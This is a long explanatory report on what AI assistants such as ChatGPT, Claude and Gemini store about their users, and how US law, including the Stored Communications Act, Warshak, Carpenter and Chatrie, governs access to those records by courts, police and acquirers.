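# Court Orders, Bankruptcies and Mergers: Who Can Get What an AI Assistant Remembers About Its User

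## What does an AI assistant remember, and who holds the record?

An AI assistant is a conversational program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that runs on a company's servers and answers individual users. The company, known as the provider, keeps a record of what each user types. Since 2024 the large providers have also added memory features, which carry facts about a user from one conversation into the next. People ask assistants about illnesses, debts and failing marriages as well as work emails, so the record can interest a detective, the other side in a divorce, or a company that wants to buy the provider. Whether they can get it depends on what the provider has on its servers and on the law, mostly that of the United States, where nearly all the cases so far have arisen.

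### What the provider holds

Most of the record is the conversation log, the stored text of the user's prompts and the assistant's replies. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT chats until the user deletes them, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Archiving a chat only hides it. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, though users can choose three months, 36 months or no deletion.

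In addition to the log, the memory store holds whatever the assistant keeps about a user across conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has a longer list, which covers chat summaries and "personalised insights", the model's intermediate reasoning, device identifiers and general location, and, for people who use the mobile app, contacts and logs of calls and messages. If a user lets ChatGPT read an email and later disconnects the mailbox, OpenAI stops fetching new mail, but the material already used stays in the old chat until the user deletes that chat.

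OpenAI also writes notes for safety rather than personalisation. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that suggested a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI keeps them separate from memory for a limited time, but does not say how many days. It still uses them when a user turns memory off.

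The provider can read nearly all of this. Google's human reviewers look at a sample of chats, and OpenAI's staff look at some conversations that automated systems flag. A provider that can read a record can also hand it over, so some designs would have the user hold the encryption key instead.

### How memory writes and reads

A memory feature has a step that writes and a step that reads. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, saved notes during the conversation, mostly in response to a cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through many past chats and composes its own notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a much stronger version that began rolling out in June 2026. This version keeps rewriting its notes, so once the trip is over, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July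 2026". Users can view and correct a page of highlights called the memory summary, but OpenAI warns that it may leave out details that memory can still use.

Anthropic has moved Claude from a daily synthesis of past chats to notes that Claude writes during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the notes as a list of short files, one per topic, which the user can open, edit or delete. For paying users, Claude also has a separate tool that searches the old conversations themselves for relevant passages. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which adds the passages it finds to the model's input alongside the new prompt.

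All three products retrieve stored information in much the same way. The provider's software picks out the notes or old passages that seem relevant and gives them to the model with the new question. The model itself does not change when it "learns" something about a user. This is convenient for the law, because an assistant's knowledge of a person is mostly ordinary text stored in an account on a server.

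### One diagnosis, from log to reply

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a week of dinners and mentions that her doctor has just diagnosed type 2 diabetes. Her message goes into the log at once. ChatGPT may also save the diagnosis as a memory, and the background process may add it to the summary. Weeks later, in a new chat, she asks for a restaurant near her office. The assistant finds the diagnosis in memory and looks for suitable menus; OpenAI gives dietary preferences as an example of a detail that can shape a web search. If the reply mentions her diabetes, the diagnosis also goes into the log of the new chat and may then be stored in as many as four places.

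Claude would not save the same sentence to memory by default. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user chooses otherwise, and a notice offers that choice. Claude never saves government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status to memory, even on request. These limits apply only to memory, so the conversation log still contains the diagnosis, and chat search can look through that log. Google, by contrast, tells users that with memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from their chats to personalise its answers.

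The diabetes example is plausible. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model labelled 21.31% of the conversations as containing personal health data. The donated files also listed the memories ChatGPT had saved, and over 95% of these entries followed a message in which the user had not asked for anything to be saved. The study detected requests by matching phrases such as "remember this" in four languages, so it would have missed requests worded differently, and the histories end in February 2026, before the latest redesign. However, an earlier study cited in *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) found a similar share, 96%.

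Zaman and Hoque also report that memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. This matters more than their other finding to anyone who later reads the record, because someone who complained of a bad month can end up with an entry that reads like a diagnosis.

Many users do not expect any of this. One participant in the interview study *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that memory "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues", and others shared this view.

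### What deletion removes

Deleting a chat does not delete a memory, or vice versa. The table lists what each provider promises for personal accounts. Besides the pages above, it draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

| What the user does | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletes a chat | Disappears from view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days. Saved memories and saved files stay. | Disappears from view at once and from back-end storage within 30 days. Memory entries stay. | Leaves the user's activity and stops feeding personalisation. Chats that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years. |
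| Deletes a memory | ChatGPT stops using it. OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days. The chat stays. | The topic goes. The chat stays. | The detail leaves the memory summary. To stop Gemini using the chat behind it, the user must delete the chat. |
| Uses a temporary chat | No history and no new memories, but it can read old ones unless the user turns that off. A copy may stay for up to 30 days. | No history, and it neither reads nor writes memory. A copy stays for 30 days. | No use for personalisation or model training. A copy stays for 72 hours. |

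If the woman with diabetes regrets her message and deletes the chat, she removes only one copy. To get rid of the fact, she must also delete the saved memory, correct the summary, and find and delete the later chat about the restaurant. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" button changes what the assistant brings up but doesn't delete the information. In Claude's current memory design, deleting a conversation does not remove the material drawn from it, as it did in the older design that Anthropic still offers to enterprise customers.

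OpenAI's 30-day schedule has exceptions for chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, or that it must keep for security or legal reasons. Anthropic may keep the chats of users who allow training for up to five years in de-identified form. It keeps chats that its systems flag as violations of its rules for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven years. It keeps anything attached to user feedback for five years. Every provider reserves the right to keep what the law requires, and in May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

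These retention periods are company policy, and companies revise them. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, reports that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its period from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out of training. At that time, Anthropic kept feedback for up to ten years, compared with up to five now.

The best evidence so far suggests that the delete button may not do everything the help page promises. Jarin and colleagues created fictional users with odd, made-up details, so that any later mention of a detail had to come from the account and not the model's general knowledge. Over June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, then questioned each assistant about its users. The memory that users could see showed about 20% less than the assistants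 had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, leakage fell sharply, but all five assistants still disclosed some details, including health information. The test used only two fictional people, and because the researchers could not look inside the companies' systems, they could not tell whether deletion was slow or had failed. Either way, an empty memory page does not confirm that the provider holds nothing.

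### Why a memory store is not a mailbox

The obvious comparison is with email, which courts and legislators have dealt with for decades. A mailbox holds messages that people wrote, each with a sender and a date. A conversation log is similar, except that one of the correspondents is a machine. The memory store differs from email in two ways.

The record can hold the provider's conclusions as well as the user's words. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) separates two steps: software extracts facts that the user stated, then derives attributes that the user never stated. A user who mentions metformin, a diabetes drug, has stated a prescription. The software may infer that she has diabetes, which may be wrong, since doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions. The paper reserves the word "memory" for the stated facts, but the products mix the two. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*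 (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memories, 16% of entries did not rest directly on what the user had told the assistant, and just over half of all entries contained psychological information about the user. A lawyer who reads an inferred entry aloud in court would be quoting the provider's software, perhaps without knowing it. Because the newer systems rewrite their notes, a summary shows the software's latest conclusions, which may differ from what was on file on the date that matters to the case.

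A memory summary also condenses the chat history. The median user in the study by Zaman and Hoque had 75 conversations and 427 prompts, and a quarter of users had more than 1,200 prompts. A person needs days to read all that, but only minutes to read a summary in which the lasting personal facts are already picked out.

This second difference matters less than it may seem, because anyone who obtains the full log can have a language model summarise it. In the research behind *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, open models given users' queries produced notes that resembled ChatGPT's own, with a similarity score of about 60%. For an investigator who has the log, the provider's summary mainly saves time. The memory store matters most when the log is gone. If a user deleted a chat two years ago, a one-line note of its contents may remain, without the conversation that would show she was joking or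 asking on behalf of her sister. Courts have had little occasion to consider this, since most decided cases concern conversation logs.

### Three ways the record changes hands

Sometimes the user has to hand over the record herself. During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, including chats the user can open and print. Police can also seize the device she reads them on. The New York Times covered such a case in 2026, in an article that The Star in Malaysia ran as *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*. A man accused of wire fraud had used Claude to prepare for talks with his lawyers, and a federal judge let prosecutors have the transcripts. Anthropic pointed out that it had shared nothing. The transcripts came to light when federal agents seized the man's devices, so even perfect privacy practices by the provider would not have protected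 him.

In other cases the demand goes to the provider. The user may not learn of it in time to object, and what she has deleted from her own screen may still be on the server. A formal demand with the force of law is called legal process, and in the United States it takes three main forms. A subpoena is a written demand for documents or testimony. A lawyer, a grand jury or a government agency can usually issue one without a judge's prior approval, but the recipient can ask a court to narrow or cancel it. A court order comes from a judge, who decides whether the party asking has shown as much need as the statute requires. A judge can also issue a search warrant, which lets police search for and seize specified evidence, once a sworn statement has shown probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

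The provider can also change owner through a merger, a purchase or a sale in bankruptcy. The logs and memories from every account can then pass to the new owner together, along with control of the servers, the help pages and the delete function. Nobody serves legal papers on the user or needs to suspect her of anything.

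## What rules protect email and files stored in the cloud?

American judges and lawmakers have the most experience with demands sent to the provider, because police and lawyers were sending them to banks, telephone companies and email services long before people used AI assistants. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution govern these demands. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government but does not restrict private parties. Lawyers in disputes over AI conversation logs now argue largely by analogy with how these laws treat email and files stored online.

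### Two kinds of service and one ban

An archived U.S. Department of Justice manual divides the Act into three parts. Section 2701 makes it a crime to break into stored messages. Section 2702 limits what a provider may disclose voluntarily, and section 2703 sets the procedure officials must follow to compel disclosure.

The Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, such as emails and texts. A remote computing service offers the public storage or processing by computer. In 1986 that might have meant a hospital sending its billing records to an outside firm's mainframe; today it includes online drives. One company can provide both services, even for the same message. Gmail is a communication service while a new email is unopened, but judges disagree about which category applies once the recipient has opened the email and left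 it on the server. The answer can change how easily police can obtain the email. Pervaiz (2026) notes in *The Stored Communications Act at 40* that the same two definitions also help determine the reach of American foreign intelligence surveillance and of the newer rules on cross-border demands.

Section 2702, the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), forbids both kinds of provider to "knowingly divulge to any person or entity" the contents of a user's communications. Contents means the message itself, not records of who wrote to whom and when. Congress listed exceptions, including the user's consent, emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and government demands that comply with section 2703, but it did not list subpoenas in civil lawsuits.

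Because of that omission, a civil litigant generally cannot get anyone's emails from the provider. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple subpoenaed the company that ran a news website's email to find out who had leaked its product plans to such sites. A California appeals court blocked the subpoena because Congress had made no exception for civil discovery. In 2008 a federal court in Virginia quashed an insurance company's subpoena to AOL for the same reason.

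The ban also applies when criminal defendants seek messages, though one defendant's case has put it in doubt. Prosecutors in California charged Adrian Pina with murdering his brother Samuel. According to Justia's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, his lawyers subpoenaed Snap and Meta for two years of Samuel's posts and messages, which they thought might show that he had a violent character. Both companies invoked the Act. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal ruled that the Act did not restrict them, because they access their customers' content for their own business purposes. The argument depends on how the Act defines protected data in a remote computing service. The definition covers only contents that the provider holds "solely" for storage or processing and may not access to provide other services.

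The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology in asking the California Supreme Court to review the decision, which they called a break with nearly 40 years of precedent (EFF, 2024). They also objected that so many companies sell advertising based on what their users write that the appeal court's reading would leave most people's messages outside the statute. After the Supreme Court took the case, EFF argued in a brief that people can reasonably expect a provider to keep their messages from outsiders even though the provider itself has access to them. The dispute matters for AI assistants too, since their providers often use conversations to train models.

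### What officials need for each kind of record

Section 2703 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, requires officials to use stronger legal process to obtain more sensitive material. They can always use a stronger form than the minimum.

| What officials want | The least the statute requires | Notice to the user beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, session times, network address, card or bank account number | Subpoena | None |
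| Other records about the account, without contents | Court order under section 2703(d) | None |
| Contents in a communication service's storage for 180 days or less | Search warrant | None |
| Contents in that storage for more than 180 days, or in a remote computing service | Subpoena or section 2703(d) order | Yes, though officials can have it delayed. With a warrant, none |

The intermediate type of order is named after subsection (d). A judge may issue it if officials offer "specific and articulable facts" that give reasonable grounds to believe the material is relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. A warrant requires probable cause, which is a higher standard because plenty of relevant material is not evidence of a crime. A provider can ask the judge to narrow an order if the request is unusually large or burdensome.

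The 180-day line made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive and people downloaded their mail to their own computers, so a message left on a server for six months looked abandoned. Free webmail has since given people room to keep everything, but an emailed love letter still loses the statute's warrant protection on day 181 simply because of its age.

Officials can also require a provider, without a judge's approval, to preserve the records it already has while they do the paperwork to obtain them. The provider must keep those records for 90 days, and for another 90 if officials ask again. If a user deletes her mail during that time, the provider may still have a copy.

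A user can sue for damages if officials obtain her messages in breach of the Act, but a criminal court can exclude the messages only if obtaining them violated the Constitution. Defendants therefore had good reason to argue that the Act's provisions allowing access without a warrant were unconstitutional.

### From bank slips to email

Under *Katz v. United States* (1967), officials carry out a Fourth Amendment search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A search normally requires a warrant. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in many of the records that companies keep about them. *United States v. Miller* (1976) concerned cheques and deposit slips held by a bank. The Court reasoned that the customer had handed them over voluntarily and had taken the risk that the bank would pass them to the government. *Smith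 v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man dialled from his home telephone. Under the resulting rule, the third-party doctrine, a person keeps no constitutional privacy interest in information voluntarily given to a third party. Read broadly, the doctrine would remove constitutional protection from everything on a provider's server.

The first appeals court to reject that reading for email did so in the case of Steven Warshak, whose company sold a "male enhancement" pill called Enzyte. Federal investigators suspected him of fraud. In 2004 they had his email provider, NuVox, keep copies of his future messages, and they later obtained about 27,000 emails with a subpoena and a section 2703(d) order. Warshak learned of this more than a year after it began.

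In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, held that the government had needed a warrant to obtain the emails. The judges wrote that people now use email as they once used letters and telephone calls, and that nobody loses privacy in a letter because the post office could open it. They distinguished *Miller* because the bank was the intended recipient of its customer's slips and used them in its business, whereas NuVox only carried messages meant for someone else. They held the Stored Communications Act unconstitutional to the extent that it let officials obtain email without a warrant.

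Warshak's emails stayed in evidence anyway, because the investigators had relied in good faith on the Act. The judges doubted that a subscriber agreement would often defeat a user's expectation of privacy, but they accepted that one might if the provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" the mail. Google and OpenAI, whose staff review some conversations, come closer to that description than NuVox did.

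Although other federal circuits did not have to follow the Sixth, the large email companies began to demand warrants for contents nationwide. In 2013 the Justice Department made warrants its policy in criminal cases. The House voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant regardless of an email's age, but the Senate did not pass the bill. An amendment put before the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) would have replaced the key parts of section 2703, but the 180-day line is still in the statute.

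### Carpenter and the geofence case

The Supreme Court first declined to apply the third-party doctrine to a large set of digital records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of Radio Shack robberies had used section 2703(d) orders to get a suspect's cell-site records, which show the masts his phone connected to. The Court held, five to four, that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The records revealed far more than a bank slip, and people could avoid creating them only by giving up their mobile phones.

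The U.S. Supreme Court did not settle whether an optional service would receive the same protection until *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. The case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras suggested that he had been on his phone, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were near a place at a particular time. Google could comply because its Location History feature logged a phone's position about every two minutes to within some 20 metres. More than 500 million people had turned it on.

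The warrant worked in three steps. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during an hour around the robbery. It then supplied two hours of movements for nine of them, including places outside the 150-metre radius. Finally, it named three people, including Okello Chatrie. Police sent Google 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

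Six justices held that the police had carried out a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It recorded a user's position about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*, and could show which floor of a building someone was on. She also thought it belonged more to the user, because people looked up restaurants they had visited and corrected the entries, making it "a personal journal of a user's movements". She compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user reasonably regards as his own even when they are stored on Google's servers.

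The government argued that two hours of data reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that an officer who opens a front door and sees only the rug has still searched the house, and that two hours is long enough to record a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic. The government also argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data, since only about a third of Google's account holders used the feature that collected it. Kagan pointed out that Google had repeatedly prompted people to use the feature and had warned Android users that their devices would not work correctly without it. More broadly, she said that sending a Gmail message or uploading a photo also requires the user to opt in to something, and she refused to decide protection app by app.

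One weakness in this reasoning, as the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy points out, is that bank accounts and telephone numbers were also indispensable to daily life in the 1970s. Kagan kept *Miller* and *Smith* in force without fully explaining why a bank customer shares his data but a Google user does not.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who supplied the sixth vote, would drop both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He concluded that the data was Chatrie's property, and so one of the "effects" that the Fourth Amendment names, because Google's terms called it the user's information and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Chatrie still owned the data after Google held it, just as a person who gives his car keys to a valet still owns the car. Gorsuch also cited state laws that treat computer data as property, but his argument relies on the contract, as did the Sixth Circuit's warning about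 subscriber agreements. Under either approach, a company could weaken a user's claim by rewriting its terms of service.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent compares Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a client's trips and uses it for marketing. He argued that a grand jury could always have subpoenaed those records and that the client would have had no grounds to object. Like the government, he stressed that the service was optional and the time period short. He also questioned the limits of the majority's reasoning, since Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments can be just as revealing and, in his view, still fall under the third-party doctrine. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who accepted *Carpenter*, also dissented, because Chatrie had volunteered data about his movements in public.

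The justices left open whether the warrant was valid. They sent the case back to the appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, to decide whether each step rested on probable cause and described its target precisely enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have rejected at least the last two steps because the police, not a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely. Even a ruling against the warrant may not help Chatrie. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that the courts will admit the evidence anyway, as they did with Warshak's emails, because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

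Kagan's comparison is the most important passage for email and cloud files, but she used them only as an illustration, and the case decided nothing about them. Lawyers at Paul, Weiss still think the warrant requirement may extend to them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* predicts that courts are more likely to protect something the more a user treats it as his own or the more it reveals about his life. On that test, a folder of private documents has a much stronger claim to protection than a shop's list of purchases.

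### When the server is in another country

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to provide the emails, which were stored in a data centre in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant has no force in Ireland and that prosecutors should ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty. The government replied that Microsoft could retrieve the emails from its American offices, so the search would not take place in Ireland.

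The federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft in 2016. The judges reasoned that Congress had written the warrant provisions to protect privacy and had not extended them abroad, and that any invasion of privacy would happen where the emails were stored. Under the ruling, a warrant's reach depended on where a company stored its data. Microsoft chose a data centre based on the country a user said she lived in, and Google's systems moved data between countries automatically. Judges elsewhere refused to follow the ruling and ordered Google to comply with similar warrants.

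The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress resolved the question the next month by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act). A provider subject to American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores the data. The justices then dismissed the case as moot.

Congress also gave providers 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change a demand for contents if they reasonably believe that the user is neither an American nor a US resident and that complying risks breaking a foreign country's law. The court weighs, among other things, each government's interests, the penalties the provider would face and the user's ties to the United States. According to the U.S. Code, this procedure covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States and give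 providers similar rights. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Under these agreements, the foreign government can also send its own demands directly to American providers, as long as it does not target Americans. If a user's country has no agreement, the provider must rely on older, judge-made rules about conflicts between countries' laws.

### What took decades, and what nobody covered

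It took 24 years after the Stored Communications Act for a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, to require a warrant for old emails. Forty years after the Act, the Supreme Court has still not decided a case about email contents. Companies have provided much of the protection in the meantime. Their own policies extended the Sixth Circuit's rule to the rest of the country. Google worked out the three-step geofence procedure with law enforcement, and in Chatrie's case the officers first asked for further data on all 19 devices and cut the list only because Google insisted. In 2025 Google moved Location History onto users' own phones, so it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. But a company can reverse policies like these, and users have no constitutional right to hold it to them.

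Section 2702 still lets a provider give records without contents, such as the times and recipients of messages, to anyone except the government. Buyers can resell those records to the government, and the *Chatrie* ruling concerned data that officials demand, not data they buy. In CyberScoop's *Supreme Court delivers ‘major win’ for tech privacy in Chatrie ruling* (2026), Don Bell of the Project On Government Oversight called on Congress to ban officials from buying such data without a warrant.

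Neither the Act nor the Fourth Amendment excuses a litigant from handing over her own mail in discovery, which covers whatever is in her possession, custody or control. Control can include messages held by a provider. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), the family of a murdered woman claimed that officials had obstructed the investigation into her death, and sought text messages still held by the city's former paging company. The Act barred the company from releasing them without consent. The judge ruled that the city controlled the messages because it could give that consent, and he ordered the family to request them from the city instead.

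## Can police and government agencies obtain a person's conversations with an AI assistant?

Police can and do obtain people's conversations with AI assistants, sometimes by reading them on the suspect's own phone. When American investigators have gone to the provider instead, they appear to have got a warrant first, but the law may not require one. Courts have not settled whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI assistants. In December 2026 a federal judge in California found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act does.

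### The warrants so far

Investigators have sought or used chatbot conversations in cases of arson, fraud, vandalism and child exploitation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a legal briefing for members of Congress. In the vandalism case, the suspect gave police the passcode to a phone and agreed to a search, and police found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. In an arson case over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, prosecutors quoted the defendant asking ChatGPT whether a person is at fault if a fire starts because of their cigarettes.

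In October 2025, Forbes revealed the first known federal warrant for user data from OpenAI. Homeland Security Investigations agents were looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material, and they knew only his online username. In a chat with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared two of his prompts with ChatGPT's replies. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The prompts were unrelated to the crime, but the text was distinctive enough to identify one account.

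The agents obtained a warrant that described the user by these exchanges and the approximate date of the Holmes prompt, 18 April 2025. It required OpenAI to supply his name, account credentials, session history and network addresses for that month. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, a blog post by a surveillance law researcher at Stanford, reports that OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet. Nobody outside the case knows what the spreadsheet contained. By the time OpenAI responded, the government had arrested a suspect.

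In January 2026 the FBI used a warrant to get a man's conversations with Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's xAI, after it had already identified him. An FBI affidavit accuses the man, Simon Tuck, of harassing and threatening the husband of a woman he used to exercise with. According to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*, agents received the prompts he had used to generate about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the man's wife. Tuck had allegedly also used Grok to write a complaint to the husband's employer.

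Suspects seldom learn of a warrant in time to contest it, but Richard Kim was able to challenge a demand for his ChatGPT records. Federal prosecutors in Manhattan had charged him with defrauding investors in Zero Edge, the company he ran. In June 2026, his lawyer asked Judge Lorna Schofield to block the demand, arguing that it was too broad and covered the wrong dates, and that the records would reveal privileged discussions between Kim and his counsel. Lee (2026) reported in *Former Goldman Sachs Casino Fraudster Moves to Quash OpenAI Subpoena Citing Privilege* that Schofield told OpenAI to hold off until she had ruled. In February, another judge in the same court had rejected a similar claim of privilege in *United States v. Heppner*.

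### How often officials ask

OpenAI received 146 government requests for the contents of conversations in the first half of 2026, 620 for records without contents and 28 in emergencies, according to its *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2024 it had received 13, 57 and one, respectively, so the total grew elevenfold in eighteen months. The total is still small for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

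OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures for the second half of 2025 that show how often a request led to disclosure.

| Requests, July to December 2025 | OpenAI received | OpenAI disclosed data | Anthropic received | Anthropic disclosed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents of conversations | 75 | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| Account records without contents | 224 | 146 | 20 | 7 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

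OpenAI disclosed user content 62 times, from 84 accounts, and Anthropic did so twice, from eight accounts. The figures don't include how many conversations officials received. Since one account can hold years of conversations, the number of requests understates how much the police may have read. Anthropic also received seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts while investigators sought the legal process they needed to see it.

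Most requests are for account records, which officials can get without a judge's approval. A federal agency with the power to issue its own subpoenas can ask for the name, email address and payment details behind an account. That is often enough to identify a user with a made-up name. The agency cannot read the conversations this way, but it may not need to if it already has a screenshot of one and wants to know who wrote it.

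The FBI can send a company a national security letter without a judge's approval, but the letter can demand only limited information about a user's identity. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can also demand the contents of conversations. Companies report these national security demands separately from other requests, and US law lets them publish only ranges. OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which reports after a one-year delay, gives a range of 0 to 99 for 2024.

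### What the providers ask for

OpenAI's policy for government requests, in force since January 2026, requires a warrant or its equivalent for the contents of conversations. A subpoena is enough for other records. Officials must identify the account unambiguously, name the kinds of records they want and give a time period. An Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and it requires a judge-authorised order under Irish law. Police outside Ireland generally have to request its data through their own governments.

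xAI has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, and its wording is looser. It releases private information in response to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", and its guidelines have no separate rule for contents. Read literally, they would let an agency obtain a Grok conversation with a subpoena. Anthropic's policy is similar, since it asks for "a validly issued subpoena or warrant" without saying which one officials need for prompts. However, its reports on government requests give a search warrant as the example of a demand for contents.

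A company's policy protects users only if the company follows it, and a user can't check that unless she knows about the request. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to tell users about requests unless the law forbids it or an exception such as an emergency applies. The law often forbids it. Under section 2705 of the Stored Communications Act, a judge can issue a gag order, which bars a provider from telling anyone about a demand, if notice might endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously harm an investigation. OpenAI says it will notify the user once the order expires, but by then officials will already have the data.

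When a gag order is in place, only the provider can object in time. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would go to court for users who cannot do so themselves, and whether it has ever fought to lift a gag order. OpenAI's published counts don't settle either question. They include 13 requests for contents in the second half of 2025 that did not lead to disclosure, but don't show whether OpenAI challenged any of them, found nothing to hand over, or sent the paperwork back for corrections.

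### Is a prompt a protected communication?

An AI assistant exchanges messages with a user and stores what she types. Lawyers disagree about whether that makes it one of the two kinds of service the Stored Communications Act covers.

Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in digital surveillance, argue that the Stored Communications Act covers conversations with AI assistants. They rely on congressional reports and debates about the law. In their reading, a prompt counts as the contents of a communication even if no other person receives it, and an AI company is at least a remote computing service, the law's category for storage and processing services.

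Pfefferkorn also argues from case law, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, that a prompt is much like a search query or the information people type into a web form, both of which courts have counted as contents. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a visitor's browser and a website's server as electronic communications, even though there is no human at the other end. Pfefferkorn thinks the assistant's reply qualifies as contents too, because the law defines contents to include information about a communication's "substance, purport, or meaning".

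That definition could also cover much of the assistant's saved memory. A saved note that a user has diabetes reveals the substance of what she typed, even if the software chose the words. The argument is weaker for a trait the software inferred, since she never communicated it to anyone. The distinction could matter because officials can get records that are not contents more easily. In the known warrants, officials asked for prompts and account details, so the question did not arise.

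Federal agents seem to agree with Pfefferkorn about the conversation log. The affidavit in the dark-web case cited the Act's provisions on compelled disclosure, though it did not specify which kind of service OpenAI runs. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may simply have copied the wording from a template for email warrants. But he also had a practical reason to cite the Act, because he worked in Portland, Maine, and federal judges can normally authorise searches only within their own districts. The Act lets a court with jurisdiction over the crime issue a warrant to a provider anywhere in the country.

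Even if the Stored Communications Act covers AI assistants, it may not require officials to get a warrant. Its text still lets them obtain the contents of communications from a remote computing service with a subpoena or a court order under section 2703(d). If ChatGPT is only a remote computing service, any warrant requirement must come from the Fourth Amendment, as the Sixth Circuit held for email in *Warshak*, or from the provider's own policy.

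*Warshak* is harder to apply to AI assistants than to email. The judges protected email partly because the email company, unlike a bank, was not the intended recipient of its customers' messages. The provider of an AI assistant receives the prompt, processes it and produces the reply, so in this respect it looks more like the bank. Section 2702 of the Act raises a similar problem, because it lets a provider disclose a message with the consent of either the sender or the intended recipient. If OpenAI counts as the recipient of everything people type into ChatGPT, it could give that consent itself, and the ban on disclosure would protect very little. The website cases establish that an exchange with a server is a communication, but not who may agree to release it.

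The Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie* (2026) helps users. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that no federal court seemed to have decided whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. In June, the *Chatrie* majority likened Google's location records to emails and documents stored online. A conversation log fits that comparison well, since the user writes half of it and can usually reread or delete it. But Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Google searches still fall under the third-party doctrine. Many prompts are hard to tell from searches, so the government could argue that *Chatrie* does not cover them.

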